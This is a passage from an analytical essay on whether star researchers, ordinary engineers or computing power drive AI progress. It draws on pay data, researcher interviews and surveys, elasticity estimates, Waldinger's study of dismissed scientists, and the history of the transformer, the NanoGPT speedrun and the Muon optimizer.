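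The example assumes that the very good researchers all notice the same things. If two of them had only one insight in common, they would have three between them, as many as the superstar. If their insights were independent, they would average 3.6 between them. Researchers who trained at the same few universities and read the same papers probably overlap a lot, but it would be strange if they overlapped completely. A lab could also hire people with different backgrounds, which might be cheaper than bidding for a star.

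Physics provides some support for the second condition. Sinatra and colleagues estimate that a physicist with a low Q of 1.2 has to write about 100 papers for the best one to get 30 citations, and that doubling the number of papers adds only about seven citations to that figure. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers gets about 250 citations. Quantity is a poor substitute for quality if only the single best result counts, but it works much better if progress comes from adding up many small improvements.

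Epoch AI notes that star researchers must also be rare to be paid so much, because a lab that already has twenty brilliant researchers may gain little from another. Pay could therefore fall as more people get experience of large training runs, even if the best of them are as good as today's best.

### Other explanations for the pay gap

Trade secrets could account for much of the premium. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab remembers which expensive experiments worked and which failed. If ten of those experiments would cost a rival $20 million each to repeat, hiring someone who knows the results could save it $200 million, even if that person's research taste is no better than average. This would explain why rivals bid so much for people from leading labs, and why the labs pay so much to keep them. If so, the premium should shrink within a year or two of someone leaving, as their knowledge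 goes out of date. Multi-year pay packages fit this explanation less well, though a company may offer them only to stop a recruit from leaving again.

Some of the pay is probably for management. Many top researchers run teams, and Epoch AI notes that Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's best-known researchers, recently described himself as a manager. People who direct large budgets earn a lot in most industries. But management is hard to separate from research taste when much of a manager's job is deciding which experiments get chips, so this explanation partly overlaps with the star-researcher view.

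Competition between the labs pushes pay up further. If a company believes that the first to automate most human work will gain a trillion dollars, raising its chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $100 million. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade a fraction of a second faster. In such a race, a high offer can make sense for the company even if the recruit is barely better than the alternative and society gains almost nothing. Companies may also overestimate how much better top researchers are, especially when bidding in a hurry.

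The remaining explanation is that some researchers really are better. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who are good at "yolo runs", training runs that combine many ambitious changes at once based on intuition, where most people would have to test the changes one by one. A researcher who could do this reliably would save a lab months and a lot of computing power. But nobody has published how often such runs fail, and people tend to remember the ones that worked.

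A lab might pay a star researcher thirty times as much as a colleague whether the star was 50% better or thirty times better, so the pay gap is a very poor measure of the ability gap. But some labs hire one researcher for $30 million when they could hire thirty at $1 million each, so these labs, which can watch researchers at work, don't consider thirty ordinary ones a good substitute for a star. That slightly favours the star-researcher view, but much less so if the labs are really paying for a rival's secrets.

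## Whether people or computing power limits progress

Paying $30 million for one researcher instead of hiring thirty others makes sense if a lab is short of computing power. A lab with chips for only ten large experiments gains more from someone who chooses those ten well than from extra people who propose an eleventh. If the lab is short of people instead, and chips sit idle while engineers write code, any capable new engineer speeds up the work and choosing experiments carefully matters less.

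### A model with two inputs

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with this formula:

output = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, K is the compute available for experiments, and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At its maximum of 1, output is a weighted sum, and a lab could make up for losing all its researchers by buying enough chips. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into multiplication, like the earlier description of progress as ideas times engineering times compute. When ρ is far below 0, the scarcer input limits output, as when a bus company has more drivers than buses. Economists call the inputs substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if it is below.

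Suppose a = 0.5, labour and compute both start at 1, and a lab then gets a hundred times the labour with the same compute. If ρ = −1, output roughly doubles:

(0.5/100 + 0.5)^(−1) = 1/0.505 ≈ 2

If ρ = 0.5, it rises about thirtyfold:

(0.5 × √100 + 0.5)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

The table gives the output for other amounts of labour, again with compute fixed.

| Research labour | ρ = −1 (complements) | ρ close to 0 | ρ = 0.5 (substitutes) |
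|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Double | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Ten times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| A hundred times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

Doubling the staff has nearly the same effect in every column, so a lab could grow for a year without learning much about ρ. The columns differ much only when labour changes a lot relative to compute.

In the top row, a lab that loses nine-tenths of its researchers suffers more if people and compute are complements than if they are substitutes. So if compute is the bottleneck, adding researchers does little, but it doesn't follow that a lab can do without the ones it has. The compute view needs something closer to the claim that a lab can do without them.

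The formula also treats all researchers as identical. One way to include research taste is to count it as extra compute, since getting twice the value from each experiment is much like running twice as many. With ρ = −1 and a hundred times the labour, output reaches only about 2. If the people choosing the experiments get 3.7 times as much from each one, as the AI Futures Project assumes for the best researcher in a thousand, output rises to about 7. At that point, more labour would add almost nothing, but better judgement would help nearly as much as a proportional increase in chips.

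### What researchers say about their own work

The most direct evidence from inside the labs comes from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, conducted in March 2024 and reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on separate chips.

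Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times. The most cautious expected thirty years of progress to take ten, and the boldest expected sixty years to take three. In the formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour gives about 2 times the output if ρ = −1, 30 times if ρ is close to 0 and 240 times if ρ = 0.5. All five estimates are below 30 times, so the researchers seem to regard people and compute as complements. The comparison is rough, partly because 900 times as many hours of work may be worth much less than 900 times as much. One interviewee suggested that having to review each other's code could slow the copies down.

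If labour increased 900-fold, nearly anything else would become the bottleneck, so most of the answers are weak evidence of what held labs back in 2024. One researcher, however, said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

The interviewees disagreed about how much it would help to choose and design experiments better. Two thought it would speed up the experimental part of a project by 15% or less, and two others thought it would do so by 2 to 5 times. One of the five called choosing experiments a crucial skill but said that many people already do it well, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so the ability to pick them would be very valuable. The star-researcher view depends on something like this last opinion being right. Such wide disagreement among people who had done the job is a reason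 to be wary of any confident estimate of how much research taste matters.

They agreed more on which kinds of work are limited by compute. Small experiments mostly take programming time, so faster programming would allow many more of them. One researcher said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, uses so little compute that a shortage of talent limits it more. Compute limits large experiments, and small ones can't always replace them. For example, training on human ratings improves large models such as GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on GPT-2 could have dropped a very good idea.

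Forethought notes that the five came from the interviewers' own professional networks and probably represent researchers who expect fast progress. A larger survey from two years earlier suggests the opposite. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. The survey went out in spring and summer 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 533 American AI researchers answered at least part of it.

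Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) report in *Resource Democratization* that 90% of respondents considered specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, but only 52% thought the same of large amounts of compute. This is weak evidence about which of them limits progress, because something can be essential without being scarce. Respondents' spending priorities are better evidence. If their project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute.

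Two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities, so their answers are little evidence about frontier labs. Heavy users of compute worried more about getting enough of it and more often put it at the top of their budget. People also adapt their plans to the compute they have. One respondent deliberately chose projects that a lack of compute wouldn't block, and someone who does that will truthfully report that compute isn't a problem. The survey is decent evidence that the supply of people limited most AI research in 2022, but most of that research wasn't aimed at building the world's best model.

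Respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven progress over the previous decade, only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% to 53%. The leading labs have since invested heavily in both compute and algorithms.

### What the labs' spending shows

Another approach is to ignore what researchers say and look at what their employers buy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a lab can easily replace people with chips, it should respond by buying many more chips per employee. If it can't, the ratio should hardly move. They measured the response with

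ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. It is another way of writing ρ, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and values above 1 mean substitutes.

Their first version gave σ = 2.58. On that estimate, a lab uses about 28% more compute per employee when pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, so people and compute are strong substitutes. But a researcher at a frontier lab may need experiments close in size to the lab's best model, and those models have grown faster than chip prices have fallen. The second version therefore counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab could afford. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make people and large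 experiments almost perfect complements.

In the formula with equal weights, the first estimate implies that a hundred times the labour yields about 35 times the output, while at σ = 0 the extra labour adds nothing. The statistical margins on both estimates are narrow compared with this gap, so nearly all the uncertainty is about which version to believe. That depends on how far small experiments can substitute for large ones, which was also an issue in the interviews.

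The data can't settle the question, because the labs don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it gives every lab the same number of frontier experiments every year, and that number is the input the second version is meant to study. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason. There are also only 27 observations, the headcounts include sales and office staff, and some of the wages come from sites such as Glassdoor.

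The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but values above 1 indicate substitutes and values below 1 indicate complements, so the second estimate falls just on the other side. Because they treat all labour as equally good, they could not measure what the best researchers add even with perfect data. More than a year later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of AI research, still cites their paper on the possible bottleneck and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future work.

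Anthropic's share sale has produced newer figures. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and another $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors. The nine-month total of $18.8 billion was more than four times that of a year earlier and made up about 55% of operating costs.

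Neither source gives a figure for staff costs, but Sacra's data allow a rough estimate. Sacra reports Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin with and without share-based pay and some charitable contributions. Subtracting about $2 billion of charges for matching donations from the difference leaves roughly $1 billion of share-based pay. If salaries and other cash pay came to about another $1 billion, which is probably an overestimate, staff cost about $2 billion that quarter, around a fifth as much as compute. Labour accounts for much more of the cost of research and development generally, around 70% according to US National Science Foundation data cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

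But much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, and much of its staff doesn't do research. If a third of its compute spending went to research and training, that amount would still exceed the estimated cost of all its staff, but the one-third figure is a guess. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want AI companies to track capital's share of their research spending, along with headcount and how they divide their compute. Several years of such figures would allow a much better test than the one Whitfill and Wu could run.

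A large bill for chips wouldn't show that chips are the bottleneck, either. A lab that can buy as many chips and hire as many people as it likes should keep spending until the last dollar on each brings the same benefit. Strictly, either is a bottleneck only if the lab can't get more of it at a reasonable price. By that standard, both look scarce. Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, and the bidding for star researchers suggests a shortage of people too, though perhaps only of top researchers.

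### Losing scientists and losing buildings

A lab chooses its staff and its chips together, so it is hard to measure their effects separately. The economist Fabian Waldinger found a case in which outside events caused some university departments to lose scientists and others to lose buildings. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and it later did the same in Austria. About 15% of scientists lost their posts, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed the facilities of some universities and left others intact.

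Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared departments that had dismissed scientists or lost buildings to bombing with those that hadn't. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings. Losing the best scientists did the most harm. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had dismissed scientists were still producing less almost fifty years after the dismissals.

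This is some of the strongest evidence that top researchers matter, because neither the dismissals nor the bombs depended on how a department's research was going. It is much weaker evidence about whether people or computing power limits progress, because a theoretical physicist can work in a borrowed room, while training a large model takes a lot of computing power. An earlier summary, *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (Waldinger, 2012), similarly notes that science has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, so it isn't clear how far the result applies today. A closer parallel to losing computing power would be a physics department that lost a tenth of its time on an accelerator.

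The comparison with AI may hold better for the lasting harm. Bombed universities could rebuild, and a lab that loses chips can rent others within months if it pays enough. Good scientists are harder to replace, partly because they prefer to work where other good scientists are. But the dismissals removed many leading scientists from German universities at once, so departments had few people of the same standard to hire. An AI lab that loses a tenth of its researchers can at least try to recruit from its rivals.

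### Whether anyone can judge ideas in advance

If compute limits progress, a researcher who picks better experiments is very valuable, but only if researchers can tell which experiments are better before running them. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft about AI and innovation, the economist Tom Cunningham compares possible ideas to a landscape nobody can see. Each spot is an idea, its height is how well the idea works, and the only way to learn the height is to go there. How much intelligence helps depends on the shape of the landscape.

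On a random landscape, every height is independent of the others, so the explorer only needs to remember which spots they have tried, and a genius does no better than anyone else. Cunningham's examples include discovering new species and mapping a genome. On a rugged landscape, nearby spots have similar heights but distant ones are unrelated. Past results help there, but the best guess about a new spot depends only on its nearest neighbours and takes a fairly simple calculation. More intelligence helps only on a regular landscape, where a deeper pattern connects distant spots, as turned out to be the case with protein folding.

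A made-up example shows how much the pattern can help. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas whose values follow a bell curve, has enough chips to test ten, and will use only the best one it finds. On a random landscape, the best of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average idea, whoever chooses them. Now suppose the landscape has a pattern and a researcher's forecasts are moderately good, with a correlation of 0.5 with the true values (0 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect). The best of the ten ideas this researcher picks will be about 2.2 standard deviations above average. To do as well by choosing at random, the lab would have to test nearly fifty ideas, using almost five times the compute.

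AI research can't be entirely random in this sense. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. On a random landscape, neither the AI systems nor the experts could have beaten a coin toss. Models also improve steadily across a wide range of scales, which wouldn't happen on a random landscape. Amodei relies on this pattern for his version of the compute view.

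Other parts of the field seem harder to predict. Marin's trial runs went smoothly, with no sign of the loss spikes that came later. In cases like this, the result of one run is a poor guide to another, and a lab may have to use the compute to find out what happens.

Where there is a deep pattern in which ideas work, the best forecast draws on every result so far, including the failures. Most of those results are in the unpublished records of labs that could afford the experiments. A brilliant researcher at a small company may therefore be worse at judging ideas than an average researcher with access to a frontier lab's records.

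## Whose work past improvements came from

Another way to judge how much top researchers matter is to look at who made past improvements. Sociologists of science argued about this long before AI labs existed, mostly using physics as their example, and AI researchers face several of the same measurement problems.

### A few great scientists or many average ones

The Ortega hypothesis is that science advances through the work of many average scientists. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre".

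In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, Jonathan and Stephen Cole (1972) tested whether important papers build on the work of ordinary scientists. If they do, they should cite ordinary scientists roughly in proportion to their numbers. According to Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, a review of the debate, the Coles took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checked whose work it cited. Physicists in nine leading departments made up 21% of the profession but received 60% of the citations. Winners of at least one award made up 26% and received 70%. Less important papers relied on the same eminent people. The Coles concluded that a few physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on, and that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer people in it.

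The figures are less extreme than that conclusion. Physicists in the nine departments received five to six times as many citations per head as the others, but the others still received 40% of the total. The Coles replied to this kind of objection that less distinguished scientists have many "functional equivalents", people who could have done the same work, whereas a theorist like Murray Gell-Mann has few. They may have been right, but they couldn't learn this from citations, which only record who did the work, not who else could have done it.

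The main criticism is that citations under-record ordinary work. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts pointed out that bibliographies are incomplete. For example, later authors may cite a paper but not the ten others it built on, and they rarely cite the technician who got the apparatus working. Nintil doubts that complete bibliographies would support the Ortega hypothesis, because scientists also leave out famous work they take for granted. If everyone who used PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, cited the paper that introduced it, citations would be even more concentrated.

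Scientists also cite work they haven't read, and these copied references give well-known papers undeserved credit. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found examples in this debate. The Coles gave the wrong page number for Ortega's remark and altered its wording, and later writers repeated errors of this kind, apparently without opening the book. Ortega had counted all modern scientists among the mediocre, because they were specialists, rather than dividing them into great and average ones.

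A much larger study still supported the Coles. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, examined nearly 870,000 papers from 2003 and found that highly cited papers cite other highly cited papers more often than average papers do. The result was much the same when they counted only references to papers published the year before, which were too recent for anyone citing them to know which would become famous. The pattern was weaker in the physical sciences, which they defined to include computer science, than in medicine and biology. They acknowledge that top papers also cite plenty of middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without it.

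Stephen Cole later turned against the idea that physics could do with fewer physicists. In 1985 he and a co-author studied the young physicists universities hired between 1963 and 1975, as hiring rose and then fell. The share who went on to do well-cited work hardly changed with the number hired, so hiring fewer people would have meant fewer good physicists. Most of the extra recruits may still have contributed little, but universities apparently couldn't tell in advance which ones would.

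### How much a few large changes contributed

Citations would be even less reliable for AI labs, which publish so little. But AI researchers can rebuild old methods and measure how much each improvement helped, which is much harder for a theory in physics.

By one earlier estimate, algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 cut the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the gain came from. They took a small transformer, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the transformer design itself, accounted for a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate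 gains would give 21.7, so some of the improvements presumably overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared whole designs at different sizes. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes more compute. The table shows their extrapolation of such trends to the compute of 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

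| Change | Reduction in compute needed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Smaller changes, equally useful at any scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All of these together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised spending extra compute mostly on larger models. Two years later a DeepMind team corrected this mistake by training more than 400 models and finding that the amount of text should grow just as fast as the model. The correction took a lot of compute and careful measurement, but not an especially original idea.

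The figure of 352 could be far off, because it is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also do better if people had spent as many years tuning them at large scale as they have spent on transformers. Even if the true figure were only 35, the transformer would still account for about 60% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument that the estimate of 22,000 may be about ten times too high.

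Some of the measured progress needed no new ideas. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so every larger training run increased it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers of the same design would appear to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with ordinary transformers. Credit for that growth is hard to divide between the transformer's inventors and the people who built and paid for the clusters.

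The experiments also leave out improvements in data. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han took a publicly known model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison excludes the move to transformers, the largest change in the table.

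Much of the improvement in data came from filtering web pages, for instance with a program that predicts which pages will make a model better. An engineer can test such a filter by training one small model with it and another without it, so this result fits the engineering view fairly well. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful filtering. They also think research on recipes was valuable mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, which their small models couldn't show. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that better data and a handful of changes that help more at large scale may explain most of the gains.

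### Where the transformer came from

If one change accounts for most of the gain, it matters how many people could have made it. The transformer's central mechanism was already three years old when the transformer appeared in 2017. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working on translation software that compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. Their solution, later called attention, let the software look back at the original sentence and give more weight to the words that mattered for the next word of the translation. The software still processed words one after another, so it couldn't take full advantage of chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

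In 2016 four researchers, including Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, built a system that used attention, without reading the text word by word, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It did as well as systems with many more parameters. Other groups were trying different ways to speed up translation. In May 2017, a month before the transformer appeared, Facebook researchers published a fast translation system based on convolutions, a technique best known from image recognition.

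The transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had eight authors, who described their contributions as equal and added a note on who did what. Uszkoreit proposed replacing word-by-word reading with attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first versions. Noam Shazeer proposed several important details, such as running many attention calculations side by side. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tested variants, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez rewrote much of the software, which improved the results and made experiments faster. Gomez was an intern who hadn't finished his first degree, and several of the others, including Shazeer, had no doctorate.

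Other people could probably have invented the transformer. Its components were public, and the largest model in "Attention Is All You Need" took three and a half days to train on eight chips, which many university groups could have managed. At least a few dozen people knew the components well and were working on the same problem. Some of them would probably have developed something similar within a few years, since newer systems were already relying more on attention.

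Making the idea work may have been harder than having it. Uszkoreit told *Wired* in 2024 that mechanisms like this need very careful implementation, often by a few experienced people, before they show any promise. Shazeer joined after overhearing colleagues discuss the project and wrote his own version of the code, which performed much better. The number of people who could have done all this in 2017 was surely larger than eight but much smaller than the number of good programmers.

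### Contests to train a model fastest

The transformer is one extreme case. Public contests are better evidence about small improvements, because they record each one and who made it. In 2018 Stanford University was running DAWNBench, a contest to train models as quickly or cheaply as possible. One task was to train an image recognition model to 93% accuracy, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. That August a team from fast.ai, a small organisation that teaches free online courses, did it in 18 minutes on 128 rented Nvidia chips, for about $40. Google's best entry, on its own specialised chips, had taken 30 minutes. One of fast.ai's main tricks was to train on small versions of the pictures first and larger versions later.

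The entry became a popular story about outsiders beating Google. One member of the team, Andrew Shaw, had learned the subject from fast.ai's course. But the team's leader, Jeremy Howard, had been president of Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning contests, and had topped its rankings as a contestant. The entry shows that a small team could beat Google at a well-defined task, but not that an average programmer could.

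The NanoGPT speedrun is a similar contest for language models, with a far more detailed history. Volunteers compete to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the model must reach an error of 3.28 on held-back text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Contestants may change almost anything except the order and content of the text, though Jordan later banned some software settings that shorten the run but require a long preparation. Since results vary by chance, contestants must repeat the run often enough to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average error meets the target. Everyone can see the winning code and build on it.

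The target comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose version of GPT-2's smallest model reached it in 45 minutes. The table shows some of the records since then.

| Date | Time | Change that set the record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's starting version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and a newer way of encoding word order |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
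| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A new software library for attention |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Smaller batches |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | An adjustable correction to attention |
| June 2026 | About 77 seconds | Changes found by an AI system |

An automated system built by the company Recursive set the June 2026 record. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives the time as 77.5 seconds, and Wang (2026) gives it as 77.34. Either way, training is about 35 times as fast as at the start.

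METR (2026) counted 36 contributors to the 77 records up to March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes. Some are listed only by username, and the rules don't require any qualifications. But the early work was concentrated. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, contributed to each of the first nine improvements, which cut the time from 45 to 7.8 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, that is half of the progress up to March 2026. He started when there were still easy gains to find, and he shared credit for several of the nine.

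A METR researcher, working with an AI assistant, classified each record by how original it was. Contributions that needed little originality, such as adopting a new library or adapting a known method, together made training 21 times as fast. Deeper ideas added a further factor of about 1.5. By origin, ideas taken directly from elsewhere gave a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from existing work 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6. Inventions became more common as known methods ran out. Muon was the only invention in the first twenty records, but about a third of the later records were inventions.

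These figures seem to show that progress came more from many small improvements than from a few brilliant ideas, but they partly depend on what METR counts as a contribution. The November 2024 record cut the time by 30%, and METR describes the contribution as essentially a switch to the new library. Writing the library was much harder, but the people who wrote it aren't listed as contributors. The contest also started from a transformer, so the work of inventing the transformer isn't counted.

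Gains have shrunk over time. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by another fifth in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that produced this drop, each saving between half a second and four seconds. In July 2026, METR very roughly estimated that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 of human labour.

*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes one of these small gains in unusual detail. Three Yale classmates worked on the contest for a course and tried about two dozen ideas. About a third failed on the first run. Others looked promising until repeated runs showed no benefit, and some saved computation but lost more time to software overhead. The students succeeded with a published method that removes redundant information from the output of attention. At full strength it narrowly missed the target, so they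 let the model learn how much of it to use in each part of the network. The change took about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds.

The students concluded that they succeeded because they added something new. A replacement for an existing part would have had to beat a version that skilled people had tuned for months. Their success is good evidence that newcomers can contribute at this scale, where a run on eight rented chips costs about a dollar and research taste matters less.

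### The Muon optimizer

Muon is the contest's best-known invention. For about a decade, most developers had trained neural networks with an optimizer called Adam. Researchers had proposed many replacements. In the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), Michael Crawshaw, a researcher joining the Flatiron Institute, calls them a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses."

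Adam treats a model's parameters as one long list, although most of them belong to two-dimensional grids called matrices. Muon takes the change that training suggests for a whole matrix, G, and splits it into separate directions:

G = USVᵀ

The columns of U and V give the directions of the change, and S gives its size in each direction. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes the sizes roughly equal, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the many weak ones. Computing U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which chips do quickly. Jordan found that Muon needed about a third less text than Adam to reach the same error and added less than 2% to the running time.

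Muon came partly from theory and partly from trial and error. Jeremy Bernstein, who was studying the mathematics of optimizers with Laker Newhouse, sent Jordan a draft that suggested the approximation. Jordan worked out many of the details in an earlier contest to train an image recognition model quickly. He described Muon in a blog post instead of a conference paper, and OpenAI later hired him. Other people had reason to believe him because anyone could run the code from the contest and time it.

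### When several people have the same idea

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently, so losing either of them would have delayed it only a little. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made. In AI, several researchers worked out backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each parameter affects the error, between the 1960s and the 1980s. In 2011, the year before AlexNet, a Swiss group was already winning image recognition contests with neural networks on graphics processors.

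An inventor is easier to replace when more groups are working on the same problem. Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of solving it in a given year. With twenty groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, and losing a group reduces it to 86%. With two groups, losing one reduces the chance from 19% to 10%. The invention of transformers was closer to the first case, since many groups were working on translation. But if the groups' ideas overlap, twenty groups may have no better chance than a few independent ones.

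Lists of repeated discoveries leave out ideas that only one person had, which makes repeated discovery look more common than it is. But researchers often drop a project when someone else publishes first, and nobody records that they were about to succeed, which makes it look less common. It isn't clear which error is larger.

Two people can also have the same idea without both making it useful. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues published an optimizer based on a similar principle in 2022, but it didn't catch on. Jordan applied the step at a different point in the calculation and used the fast approximation. Without Jordan, someone would probably have tried the idea again, but perhaps not for several years.

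Stories about outsiders have a related problem, survivorship bias, because they cover only people who succeeded. Jordan and the fast.ai team are well known because they won. Nobody knows how many equally unconventional people spent a year on a similar project and got nowhere, and the speedrun's official history doesn't list failed attempts. Some of these stories also mistake experienced researchers for outsiders. DeepSeek's staff, for example, were said to be inexperienced but had solid research records. Survivorship bias affects stories about famous researchers too, and most of the optimizers in Crawshaw's graveyard came from professionals.

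### Whether small-scale gains hold at frontier scale

The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, so its improvements matter for frontier labs only if they still work in models thousands of times larger. Jordan concedes that some won't, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. But he scaled up an early version of the winning code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the larger GPT-2 on a test of common sense. The training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version.

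Muon has also worked in much larger models. The Chinese lab Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and Zhipu used it for GLM-4.5. Moonshot first had to adjust the size of Muon's updates, and later added a limit on values in the attention layers that were growing too large. The volunteers' invention therefore carried over only after engineers with access to a big cluster had found and fixed problems that don't appear in small models. Gundlach and colleagues also found that Adam's advantage over an older optimizer stayed about the same at every size they tested, which suggests that gains from optimizers may carry over better than most.

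Muon is an exception among the speedrun's 77 records, though. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of Gundlach's co-authors, warns that the contest doesn't capture effects that depend on scale and that contestants exploit quirks of the benchmark. A change that saves half a second on exactly eight chips may be useless on 10,000.

Wrongly rejecting a method after small-scale tests may be a more serious error than wrongly accepting one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that algorithmic progress has so far mostly favoured large training runs. In an extreme version of its model, algorithmic improvements beyond what the available compute can use have no effect until the developer gets more chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might even make small models worse and large ones better, so a talented volunteer testing it on eight chips would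 reject it.

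## What happens when leading researchers change employers

When a leading researcher moves from one lab to another, both labs keep their chips, so the move is a rough natural experiment. On the star-researcher and engineering views, the old lab should fall behind and the new one should catch up. On the compute view, neither lab's position should change much.

Comparing a researcher's old and new labs can also help to separate their ability from their knowledge. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, OpenAI loses their ability but still has the knowledge they share, such as the details of its data mix. So if the new lab catches up and the old one carries on as before, the recruits probably contributed mostly knowledge. Knowledge from one rival can't by itself take a lab past that rival, though combining knowledge from several could.

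### Four groups of departures

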